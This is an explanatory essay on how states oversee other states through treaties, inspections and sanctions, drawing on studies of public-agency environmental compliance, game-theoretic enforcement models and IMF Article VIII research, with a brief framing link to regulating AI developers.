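# When Governments Regulate Other Governments: International Oversight of States and What It Implies for AI

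## How regulating a government differs from regulating a firm

Oversight of states is any arrangement in which other governments or an international body set rules for a state, check whether it follows them and respond when it doesn't. It resembles the regulation of companies, except that nobody can close a state short of war. A regulator can fine a firm, take away its licence and ultimately close it, and a competitor will usually take over its customers. No authority has the power over governments that an environmental agency has over a power company, yet governments do accept inspections, public ratings, fines and trade penalties from one another. Powerful artificial intelligence raises the same difficulty, because the government that would ordinarily regulate a developer may also be its customer, its sponsor or the developer itself.

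### The basic terms

Most oversight of states starts from a treaty, a written agreement between states that is governed by international law and intended to be binding. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the title on the document (convention, protocol, charter) normally makes no legal difference. Treaties often require ratification as well as signature. In that case, signing shows willingness and obliges the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound later, when it ratifies, which gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Unlike a power company subject to a pollution law, a state may also exclude or change the effect of particular clauses on itself by attaching a reservation, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose.

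The International Law Commission's draft articles on the *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) define an international organisation as a body that states create by treaty or a similar instrument and that has its own legal personality. Legal personality means that the organisation can hold rights and duties in its own name. It does not by itself include any power to give orders to member states.

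Compliance is conduct that matches a rule, whether or not the rule caused it, while effectiveness is the change in conduct that the rule causes. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, shows that a rule can have much of one and little of the other. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly the number of whales the industry wanted to take, so compliance was nearly perfect and effectiveness close to nil. (Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, so actual compliance was lower than it had appeared.) Los Angeles, by contrast, failed for decades to meet federal air quality standards, but the number of days on which it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated sixty or fewer in 1999. Raustiala grants that other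 factors may have contributed, but he credits the law with part of the improvement.

The whaling treaties and the air quality standards differ in how much they required. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this the depth of an agreement: how far it obliges states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country was going to cut a pollutant by 10 percent anyway and a treaty requires 12, the treaty has a depth of two percentage points. Nobody can observe what the country would have done, so Downs and his co-authors suggest estimating it from the country's position on the day of signature or from the trend in the years before, though they admit that either estimate is crude.

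Some political scientists concluded that compliance rates are close to useless as evidence. Hafner-Burton, Victor and Lupu (2011), in *Political Science Research on International Law*, observe that some of the most effective legal institutions have very low formal compliance. Putnam (2019) replies that researchers have overcorrected, and that discarding compliance as a variable makes it harder to see how law affects behaviour. She has a point in practice, because an inspector can check whether a state has kept to a limit, but not whether the limit changed anything, since that depends on what would have happened without the treaty.

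### Three arrangements and four steps

States can check one another directly. For example, when two governments agree to lower their tariffs, each watches what the other charges at the border, and if one cheats, the other raises its own tariffs again. States can also hand part of the work to an international body, as they did when they had the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A single powerful government can also act alone, by admitting foreign aircraft, ships or food only if the authorities in the country of origin meet its standard. The foreign government may never have agreed to that standard, but it complies because its exporters or airlines want access to the market.

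Actual arrangements often mix these forms, and all of them need a rule, information about what the state is doing, a judgement on whether that conduct breaks the rule, and a consequence if it does. Specialists use "monitoring" to mean gathering the information, "verification" to mean using it to judge whether a state has kept a particular commitment, and "enforcement" to mean penalizing a state that has not.

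Under a domestic statute, all four steps take place within one legal system. The American Clean Air Act is typical. Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make the rules, inspectors and company reports supply the information, the EPA or a state-level agency determines whether a plant is in violation, and the same officials can then issue a warning, an order or a fine. Between states, the steps tend to be divided among different bodies, and an arrangement can be strong at one step but lack the next. An international body may collect the information but leave its member governments to judge whether a state has complied, or it may deliver a judgement but have no means of penalizing a violation.

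### Public agencies under American environmental law

Governments also regulate other governments within a single country, where researchers can measure the difference between public and private targets. A city that runs a water utility must meet the same drinking water standards as an investor-owned company. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, used this overlap to study whether public bodies comply as well as firms do and whether regulators treat the two alike. Earlier work was almost entirely case studies, most often of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. The TVA resisted two environmental statutes while building the Tellico Dam, lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases, and finally obtained an exemption from Congress.

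In Konisky and Teodoro's theory, a regulated body complies when it expects to lose less by complying than by violating. A public and a private plant pay the same for a filter, but they raise the money differently. A firm can often pass the expense on to its customers, while the manager of a public agency must also win political support for higher charges or a bigger budget. The agency also risks less by violating. It is less likely to be penalized and more likely to succeed in an appeal to courts or legislators, and it has no competitor that could take its customers or alarm shareholders. Konisky and Teodoro assume that the penalties themselves are equally large for both. They therefore expect public bodies to commit more violations than firms even when the same rules apply to both.

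The regulator faces a comparison of its own, between the cost of tolerating a violation and the cost of penalising it. Konisky and Teodoro set this out in words, but a little algebra makes the consequence easier to see. Let *T* be the harm of leaving the violation alone, *k* the cost of imposing a penalty, and *q* the chance that the violator gets the penalty overturned. A successful appeal leaves the regulator with the violation it wanted to stop, so penalising costs *k* + *qT* in expectation. The regulator should act only if

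*T* > *k* + *qT*, or equivalently *T* > *k* / (1 − *q*).

Suppose that *k* is 2 units. If appeals succeed one time in ten, a violation is worth pursuing when its harm exceeds about 2.2. If they succeed six times in ten, the harm has to exceed 5. Public agencies win appeals more often than firms do, so *q* is higher for them. *k* is also higher, because the regulator may depend on the agency for an essential service or sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants. A range of moderately harmful violations is therefore worth punishing in a firm but not in a government.

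To test this, Konisky and Teodoro used EPA records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the utilities. They chose these types of facility because public and private ones do much the same things, unlike a town incinerator and a corporate aluminium smelter. For air pollution, they recorded whether a facility was out of compliance at any point in a year, and whether it was a "high-priority violator", a status for facilities that fail, often persistently, to meet core obligations. For water, they separated health violations (too much of a contaminant, or missing treatment) from monitoring violations (samples not taken, or results not reported). Their regressions controlled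 for factors including the type or size of facility, earlier violations, local income and unemployment, the state and the year.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance, Clean Air Act | about 9% more likely | yes |
| High-priority violator, Clean Air Act | about 20% more likely | yes |
| Health violations, Safe Drinking Water Act | 14% more | yes |
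| Monitoring violations, Safe Drinking Water Act | 29% more | yes |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | about 1% less likely | no |
| Fine after an air violation | about 20% less likely | yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | probability lower by 0.03 | no |

The percentages make the underlying differences look larger than they are. For both air measures, the gap is about one percentage point in a given year, against averages of roughly 11 and 5 percent. The largest gap, in monitoring violations, is 0.18 extra violations per utility per year. It is also the most informative, because a missed sample is nearly always a failure of management, whereas poor river water can push a utility over a contaminant limit through no fault of its own.

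The evidence on violations is fairly solid for these types of facility. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air sample to every facility that reports to the federal government, the gap kept its direction but was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of plants in the larger sample. They may be right, but it is also possible that power plants and hospitals are unusual. The evidence on punishment is weaker, because only the gap in fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the gap for water utilities still deserves attention because their data cover nearly the whole population, but a difference of that size could easily be noise. The records also do not show why the gaps exist. The theory's central claim about political costs rests on earlier research, and Konisky and Teodoro call for case studies to check it.

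In Indiana University's press release on the study, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against treating the findings as an argument for privatisation and mentioned stronger incentives and practical assistance as alternatives. Regulators of states have only these alternatives, because a state body such as a ministry of defence cannot be privatised to make it easier to fine.

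### What carries over to states

The study covers only American facilities under two American statutes, with no treaties or sovereign states involved. Researchers could not repeat it internationally because no private firms do a state's job under the same treaty, so they would have no comparison group. Its reasoning about costs is still useful for international oversight, and much of it seems to hold there.

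Penalties fall on the wrong people in both settings. When a regulator fines a public water utility, the residents it is supposed to protect pay the fine, and when the European Union fines a member government, taxpayers pay. Retaliatory tariffs hurt exporters who had no part in the breach and raise prices for buyers in the country that imposes them. The target may also have political allies, as the TVA did in Congress, and a state under scrutiny has friendly governments that can vote or lobby for it in the body judging it. The overseer also depends on the target. International inspectors need the host state for entry and records, much as the EPA needs a city to keep the water running. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues quote at length, add that a government tempted to retaliate may need the violator's support on some later matter. All of this raises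 *k* in the algebra above.

International oversight of states differs from domestic regulation in that it usually requires consent. The Safe Drinking Water Act binds utilities that never agreed to it and cannot withdraw. Domestic law rests on the power of a majority to bind a minority, as Raustiala points out, whereas international rules are bargains among formal equals and, with few exceptions, bind only the states that accept them. A government can stay out, attach a reservation, withdraw later, or help write a rule that it already meets. Konisky and Teodoro's reasoning suggests that governments will break rules often, but governments that choose their own rules can keep the violation rate low by agreeing only to undemanding ones. A government's clean record under a treaty is therefore weaker evidence of successful oversight than a plant's clean record under the Clean Air Act, because the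 plant could not choose its rules.

Access to courts also differs. A city cannot refuse the jurisdiction of the courts that back the EPA. The nearest international equivalent is the International Court of Justice, the main judicial organ of the United Nations. According to the court's *The Court at a glance*, it can hear a dispute only when one or more states ask it to, and the states concerned must have accepted its jurisdiction. States can do so in advance by a general declaration, and the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* listed 74 that had done so by mid-2024, well under half of the organisation's members. UN News (2024) contrasts it with the Court of Justice of the European Union, a supreme court to which national courts can turn, but that court exists because the member states created it by treaty. Elsewhere,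 there is usually no court with automatic authority over a dispute, and any response to a breach depends on governments that are willing to bear the burden.

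## How much punishment an agreement needs

Governments that punish a breach of an international rule usually harm their own interests too, and many would rather not do it. How much this reluctance matters depends on why states break rules. If most breaches are accidents, discussion and practical help will deal with them easily, but if most are deliberate, an agreement without penalties will last only while nobody has much to gain by cheating. Lawyers and political scientists argued about this throughout the 1990s.

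### Breaches that nobody planned

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, set out what became known as the managerial approach, which treats a breach as a problem to solve rather than an offence to punish. They assume that states generally tend to comply, but admit that nobody can prove it. A count would have to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They still find the assumption plausible, for three reasons. Officials have no time to reassess whether each rule is worth following, so they comply by default. States can often shape a treaty to suit them over years of negotiation. And anyone who proposes an outright violation has to do a lot of persuading within their own ministry.

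On this view, deliberate breaches are rare, and unclear wording causes trouble more often. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war treaty on trade, forbade quotas on imports. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales. The United States had imposed no official quota, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it had broken the agreement. More detailed drafting only partly solves this problem, because precise rules create loopholes, as they do in tax law.

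Some governments cannot do what they have promised. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but sulphur emissions come from power stations and cars, so a government that promises to cut them needs regulations, inspectors and money. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required its members to report how much of these chemicals they consumed each year. Four years later, only about half had reported in full. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts set up by the members concluded that these countries lacked the knowledge and technical skill to collect the data. Large economic changes also take years, so a state that is on its way to compliance will look like a violator if checked too early.

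Chayes and Chayes distrust sanctions because they are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Governments seldom use sanctions, and Chayes and Chayes think the attention they receive distracts from methods that do more to secure compliance: better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency about what each state is doing. Governments usually press a suspected violator by making it explain itself. They examine each excuse in turn until the state must either comply or openly defy the rule, and even powerful states find open defiance uncomfortable.

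Their example is a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. Moscow claimed that the radar tracked objects in space. The United States pressed the matter for years without leaving the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to get rid of it. Besides trying to persuade Moscow, Washington had linked the issue to progress on further arms control agreements, so Moscow stood to lose something by holding out.

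### Why deeper agreements need stronger threats

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement is rare, but they reject the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. They imagine a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 percent and finds that its orchestras make no more mistakes than those elsewhere. The orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as states can maintain high compliance by signing undemanding treaties.

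In a model of two trading states, the temptation to cheat grows as a treaty demands more. Each state starts with a tariff of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other cuts. This is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both end up worse off if both cheat. A treaty can survive in such a game if a state expects to lose the treaty's benefits by cheating. When one state raises its tariffs, the other does the same for a fixed number of periods before they cooperate again.

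The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, so a benefit in the next period is worth 95 percent of the same benefit today. A cheater that loses the treaty for two periods therefore loses 0.95 + 0.95² ≈ 1.85 times the treaty's benefit in one period. That loss is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Under an approximation in Downs and colleagues' appendix, doubling a small cut roughly doubles the benefit but quadruples the extra gain from cheating.

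Longer trade wars can make up the difference only up to a point. Governments give less weight to losses further in the future, so even in an endless trade war the cheater loses at most 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19 times one period's benefit. In the model, that threat can support a tariff cut of at most 37.19 percent. Even if both governments wanted a deeper cut, neither could trust the other to keep to it.

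The figure of 37.19 percent depends on the model's assumed payoffs and is not a prediction about any actual negotiation. More generally, a penalty has to take away at least as much as the violator gained, regardless of the harm to others. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of an environmental treaty. Deterring a state that would save 20 million dollars by violating the treaty takes a larger threat than deterring one that would save 2 million.

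The same article reports a test of whether governments behave as though they believe this. Downs and two colleagues examined the fifty multilateral environmental agreements in a United Nations register that were in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified a sanction, a procedure for imposing one, a fine or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers then scored each agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement. The two scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match, and a result that strong would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

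This is decent evidence that demanding agreements and enforcement go together, but it doesn't show that enforcement makes states comply. The depth score measures how much conduct changed after an agreement was signed, which is closer to effectiveness than to depth as defined earlier, and it includes changes that might have happened without the agreement. Enforcement clauses might have produced the change, or governments might have attached them to the agreements they took most seriously. The sample leaves out treaties that the United States never signed, and the enforcement score covers only what the texts provide for. Downs calls the depth measure crude and the data a small first step. A better test would compare equally deep agreements with and without enforcement, but he found too few deep agreements without it to do so.

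Those that do exist often have a poor record of compliance. Eleven international fisheries commissions issued ambitious rules with weak enforcement, and compliance was bad even among rich countries that could have monitored their fleets. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser that exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Downs and colleagues concede that the treaty left terms such as "naval base" undefined, but that kind of ambiguity doesn't explain the oversized cruisers.

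Arms control at the end of the Cold War is harder for them to explain. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces eliminated a class of missiles in Europe, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty cut warheads by about 40 percent, both without enforcement provisions. They reply that these cuts look deep only compared with the plans of a Soviet system that no longer exists. That is reasonable for the strategic arms treaty, but the two sides signed the missile treaty in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A better defence may be that neither treaty needed penalties, because each side knew the other could rearm.

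### How likely detection has to be

The tariff model assumes that a cheater gets caught. A small change to the standard repeated game shows what happens when cheating might go undetected. Suppose a state gets *c* in each period while the agreement holds, *d* in a period in which it cheats, and *n* in each period after the agreement has collapsed, with *d* > *c* > *n*. The discount factor is δ, and the other side detects a breach with probability *p* and then ends the agreement for good.

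A state that always complies receives *c* in every period, which is worth *c* / (1 − δ) today. A state that cheats once receives *d* now. From the next period on, it receives *n* if the other side caught it and *c* if not, so that cheating is worth

*d* + δ[*pn* + (1 − *p*)*c*] / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when *c* / (1 − δ) is no smaller than this amount. Rearranging gives the condition for keeping the agreement:

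*d* − *c* ≤ δ*p*(*c* − *n*) / (1 − δ).

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating, and the right side is the expected loss, which is the value of all future cooperation multiplied by the chance of losing it. With *c* = 3, *d* = 5 and *n* = 1, cheating brings an extra 2 units now and puts 2 units at risk in every later period. To deter cheating, the other side needs to detect only 11 percent of breaches if δ is 0.9, but 67 percent if δ is 0.6. A government might care that little about the future if it expects to lose power soon, or believes a technology will give it a decisive advantage within a year or two. Once δ falls below 0.5, even certain detection is not enough to deter cheating in this example.

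In the formula, *p* matters only because it multiplies *c* − *n*. If other states discover a breach and carry on as before, *n* equals *c* and the expected loss is zero, however good the monitoring. This bears on the managerial case for transparency, in which Abram and Antonia Chayes, as quoted by Downs and colleagues, hold that a high chance of discovery would deter a would-be violator whether or not it expected sanctions. Transparency could still deter on its own if discovery reduced the gain from cheating, *d*. A secret weapons programme is worth less once rivals know of it and can prepare. But a country that imposes a forbidden tariff does so in public and still profits from it.

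Both sides of the debate cite oil pollution by tankers as evidence. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but nobody was watching, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, governments agreed to require new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks so that it would never mix with oil. Compliance was almost complete. Chayes and Chayes credit a standard that officials could easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain or turn away a tanker without the right certificate, at a cost to the owner of about $20,000 a day. Because the same reform made violations both easier to detect and more expensive, the case cannot show which change mattered more.

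### Mistaken accusations

An endless punishment seems to be the best threat if monitoring never raises false alarms, because it harms a cheater most and a state that complies never suffers it. After a false alarm, though, a state that retaliates in kind will punish an innocent partner. The partner may retaliate in turn, and cooperation can break down even though nobody cheated.

The repeated game can include this. Suppose that monitoring raises an alarm with probability *p* when a state has cheated and with a smaller probability *f* when nobody has. Let *V* be the value to a complying state of an agreement in good order, and *P* the value of its position when a punishment begins. Then

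*V* = *c* + δ[(1 − *f*)*V* + *fP*],

and cheating doesn't pay as long as

*d* − *c* ≤ δ(*p* − *f*)(*V* − *P*).

This example keeps *c* = 3, *d* = 5, *n* = 1 and δ = 0.9, and sets *p* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.05. Without false alarms, the agreement is worth 30 to each state. If every alarm ends the agreement permanently, a false alarm will end it after twenty periods on average, and its value falls to about 23.8. If an alarm only suspends cooperation for two periods, the value is about 28.4. The two-period suspension still deters cheating, but barely, because the expected loss from cheating is 2.05 and the gain is 2. A one-period suspension would be too weak to deter it. The best punishment in this example is therefore the shortest one that deters cheating, because a longer one increases the losses from false alarms without preventing any more cheating.

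Downs accepts that smaller penalties are one answer to false alarms, but he prefers large penalties imposed only on stronger evidence. This can work better if stricter proof removes enough errors. If it reduced false alarms to one in 200 periods while still exposing one breach in five, ending the agreement for good would deter cheating, and the agreement would be worth about 29.1 to a complying state, slightly more than with the two-period suspension. Downs acknowledges that the difficulty is political. A government that waits for conclusive proof can be accused of ignoring violations, and it may retaliate early to avoid looking weak. Limited punishment is safer where governments can't improve the evidence or can't wait for it.

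Leaders may also want mild penalties so that they can break the rules themselves when they need to. Downs suggests this explains the weak enforcement of GATT. Governments expected free trade to help them politically most of the time, but thought they might need to protect an industry in a severe recession. They couldn't predict when, and a clause allowing exceptions on demand would have invited abuse. Moderate penalties discouraged routine cheating but let a government break a rule and accept the penalty when domestic pressure became too great.

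### Enforcement and hard bargaining

States have to settle an agreement's terms before they can keep it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modeled both stages together and found that a condition that helps states keep agreements can make agreements harder to reach.

Two states first choose between two possible deals, *x* and *y*. Both prefer either deal to none. State 1 prefers the first deal, which gives it *x*, to the second, which gives it a smaller amount, *y*. State 2 gets 1 − *x* from the first and 1 − *y* from the second, so it prefers the second. They hold out until one concedes, and while they wait each bears a cost of non-cooperation, *c*₁ or *c*₂ (both separate from the *c* used above). Once they have a deal, they play a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which any breach, once observed, ends cooperation permanently. The states discount the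 future at a rate *r*, so a low *r* means they care a great deal about later years.

A low *r* makes a deal easier to enforce, as does a shorter delay between a breach and its discovery. If neither deal would be enforceable, there is no reason to bargain seriously, since a state can concede anything it doesn't mean to honour. If both would be enforceable, the winner of the bargaining keeps its advantage for as long as the deal lasts. That prize is worth (*x* − *y*) / *r*, which becomes very large as *r* falls. Waiting also costs less, because a patient state loses little by settling later. When the states don't agree at once, the expected delay is

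(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

If the deals are 0.7 and 0.3 and each state's costs are 0.2, the expected delay is 0.4 / *r* years, where *r* is the annual discount rate. The delay is four years at a rate of 10 percent and twenty years at 2 percent.

The long horizon causes the delay here, rather than harsher penalties on their own. Stronger enforcement matters when it turns a deal that nobody would have kept into one that will last, because only then are the terms worth fighting over. Slow negotiations can therefore be a sign that states expect the result to bind them. The model also suggests that enforceable deals will tend to favour powerful states. A state that loses little without an agreement has little reason to keep one that favours the other side, so the only deal that would hold may be one in its own favour.

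Enforcement is sometimes a greater obstacle than bargaining. Drezner (2000) found that joint economic sanctions fail because firms evade the restrictions and governments backslide, not because of bargaining problems. Collective punishment is itself an agreement that states are tempted to break. This supports the managerial doubts about sanctions, and it means that a threatened penalty may be smaller in practice than in the models.

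### Which breaches each side explains

Treaties can start undemanding and become stricter, which is one reply to the charge that the managerial approach suits only undemanding treaties. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the ozone layer. A 1985 convention required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by the same date. A strict treaty in 1985 might have attracted few members.

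Downs and colleagues doubt that the ozone case proves much, citing economists who concluded that the protocol mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Downs later compared fourteen environmental agreements that began with broad membership and soft obligations to seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical soft agreement achieved significantly less cooperation, even after he allowed for the number of members, and nearly a third of the soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. Membership in the strict agreements still grew by an average of 308 percent. With only twenty-one agreements, though, the comparison can't rule out that the strict ones did better because their founders were keener to cooperate from the start.

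A second managerial reply is that an agreement can survive a lot of cheating. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to the speed limit on American highways, which the average driver exceeds by perhaps ten miles an hour while the police mostly let it pass. Breaches need only stay at a level the other members can accept. The United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations but did not seriously move to leave the treaties, because the central bargain was intact. The repeated game with permanent punishment leaves out this tolerance, because one detected breach ends cooperation for good.

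The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chayes and Chayes would keep coercion for egregious cases, and Downs agrees that most treaties need little enforcement and that joint problem-solving is often the best response when such treaties run into trouble. The managerial account explains the missing ozone reports well, along with honest disputes over vague wording and slow progress towards a distant target. It doesn't explain oversized warships, overfishing by rich countries or protection for favoured industries well. The enforcement account fits these cases better because the governments understood the rules and could have followed them, but gained by breaking them.

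Many breaches are harder to classify as deliberate or unintended, because a government can choose to be vague or incapable. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause ambiguous because they could not agree on anything clearer, and Downs suspects that states then use the ambiguity as cover. A ministry may lack inspectors because its leaders never wanted them. One way to find out is to offer a clearer rule or money for inspectors. A state whose problem was confusion or poverty should accept, and its record should improve, while a state that benefits from the breach will probably find another excuse. But if only violators receive help, other governments may conclude that they would also gain by falling short.

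## Who joins treaties and what joining changes

Governments that already intend to follow a rule are the most likely to accept it. So if a treaty's members behave better than other states, some or all of the difference may come from this selection effect rather than from the treaty.

The error can be large. Suppose that 50 countries favour open markets and impose a certain trade restriction in 10 percent of years, while 50 others distrust open markets and impose it in 70 percent of years. A treaty bans the restriction but changes nobody's behaviour. If 40 of the countries that favour open markets join and only 10 of the others do, members will impose the restriction in (40 × 10 + 10 × 70) / 50 = 22 percent of years and non-members in 58 percent. The treaty will seem to have cut restrictions by 36 percentage points, although it had no effect. Following the same countries over time doesn't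 remove the problem. If a new finance minister abolishes the restriction and signs the treaty a year later, the country's record will improve around the time it signs, but not because of the treaty.

The error can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, gives the example of a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Only the sick take it, so its users may be less healthy than everyone else even if it works. For the same reason, a treaty that mainly attracted governments with bad records could look harmful.

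### A promise to keep foreign exchange available

Political scientists have debated selection in most detail using Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. A member that accepts the article promises to let people obtain the currency they need for ordinary international payments, such as import bills or loan interest. Members can postpone the promise indefinitely, and about half waited more than thirty years, but once they make it they can never formally take it back.

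Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argues that governments make this promise to convince traders and investors that they will keep their economies open. The IMF rarely punishes a breach, and signatories that borrowed from it were more likely to impose restrictions than those that did not. Investors, however, can take their business to a neighbouring country. Consistent with this, signatories were far more likely to break the promise when others in their region also had restrictions. They were less likely to break it if they had a reputation for the rule of law at home, but being a democracy made no difference.

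To find out whether the promise itself changed behaviour, Simmons compared signatories and non-signatories among 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Before any adjustment, non-signatories had restrictions in 76 percent of yearly observations and signatories in 26 percent. Her regression controlled for economic conditions, such as growth, payments deficits and volatile import and export prices, and for how long a country had gone without restrictions. With these held equal, the chance of a restriction was 87 percent without the promise and 69 percent with it. This 18-percentage-point gap widened to 27 points two years after a country last had restrictions, then shrank to nothing by the sixth year.

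The gap shrinks partly because the risk of bringing restrictions back was already low. Among countries that had gone five years without restrictions, the chance of bringing them back was 5.8 percent without the promise and 3.5 percent with it. That is a difference of only 2.3 points, but it means signatories were 40 percent less likely to bring restrictions back.

Simmons acknowledged that some of the same conditions affected both whether a country signed and whether it restricted payments, and that she had not corrected for this. To do so, she would have needed a factor that influenced signing but was otherwise unrelated to restrictions, and she saw no obvious candidate.

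### Screening or constraining

A strong belief in open markets might lead a government both to sign and to avoid restrictions, but economic statistics can't measure that belief. Von Stein reused the same data and found that the share of signatories with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before signature, from 70 percent to 31 percent. IMF officials usually encouraged a member to sign only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions, which helps to explain the timing.

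Her statistical model uses one equation to predict whether a state signs, and separate equations to predict whether signatories and non-signatories impose restrictions. Each equation has an error term, which represents the influences she didn't measure. If those influences make a state more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions, the error terms for signing and restrictions will be negatively correlated, and an ordinary regression will wrongly attribute the influences' effect to the treaty. The correlation was −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, though the latter was not statistically significant. After this correction, Article VIII lowered the chance of a restriction by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without restrictions and by almost nothing in later years.

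von Stein concludes that the article mainly screens states. A government has to give up its restrictions before it can sign, so those that are unwilling to do so stay out. Investors can still learn something from a signature on this account, much as an employer can learn something from a degree awarded by a university with a hard entrance exam and poor teaching.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that expects a treaty to bind it will think hard before signing. It may also improve its record in advance, so the improvement before signature would be partly an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this possibility but doubted it, because signatories were much more likely to have restrictions in later years than in the year they signed. A government that had reformed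 to build a reputation would have been unlikely to damage it so soon.

Simmons and Hopkins also found a fault in her model. The equation for signing includes a variable that marks all the years after signature. Only signatories have such years, so the variable predicts signing perfectly, and the method then has no valid solution. The model estimated a probability of signing above 0.999999 for 1,232 observations.

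They then ran her model twice, once as she designed it and once with the correlations between the error terms set to zero, which removes only the correction for selection. The table gives the estimated reduction in the chance of a restriction, in percentage points.

| Years since last restriction | Without correction for selection | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
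| 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Correcting for selection changes the estimate by only about four points in the first two rows, and the effect collapses in the third row with or without the correction. Most of the fall from 27 points to 13 therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. When Simmons and Hopkins put von Stein's treatment of time into the original model, the estimate dropped to about 12 points with no correction for selection. This undermines von Stein's explanation of the difference, but it doesn't vindicate the original figure, which more than halved after a reasonable change of method.

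They made a new estimate using matching, in which researchers pair each signatory with a non-signatory that resembles it on everything they can measure. They divided the data into six-year windows. In 66 windows a country signed in the fifth year, and another 1,634 were available for comparison. Both members of each pair had restrictions in the same number of the first four years, and they had similar economies, openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade agreement. The last two measures served as evidence of the political will that von Stein had treated as unmeasurable. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

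The matched signatories were 17.7 percentage points less likely to have restrictions in the year they signed, though the 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. In the following year they were 24.2 points less likely, with an interval from 3.9 to 43.1. These figures are close to the original ones, but they come from an unusual group of countries. In the matched sample that Simmons and Hopkins describe in detail, 66 percent of signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed. The IMF generally didn't let a country sign with restrictions in place, so many of these governments probably lifted them in order to sign. The comparison can't separate the effect of that requirement from the effect of the promise afterwards, and it stops one year after signature. It also assumes that the paired countries don't differ in anything the researchers failed to measure, which was the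 original worry.

Changes of government offer another test, because a new government inherits a promise it did not choose. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that in Article VIII countries where power had shifted to the left after signing, the promise still made restrictions less likely. The signing government's beliefs cannot easily explain that result. Together, the studies suggest that Article VIII made some governments less likely to bring back restrictions in the first year or two after lifting them, probably by 10 to 25 percentage points. Much of the raw 50-point gap existed before they signed.

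### How a treaty works inside a country

Investors have less reason to punish a government for torturing prisoners than for blocking payments. Foreign governments seldom punish it either, because torture does not hurt their trade or security. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argues that pressure to comply with human rights treaties must come mainly from people inside the country, and that ratification can help them apply that pressure.

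A treaty can put a subject on the national agenda. A legislature that had no plans to discuss domestic violence or the treatment of detainees may have to do so when the government asks it to approve a convention. After ratification, people may be able to sue under the treaty, either because their courts apply treaties directly or because parliament has written the terms into a statute. A judge who might have dismissed a moral complaint then has a legal text to interpret. Outside court, campaigners can point out that the government itself accepted the rule, which makes it harder for ministers to dismiss their demands as foreign or extreme.

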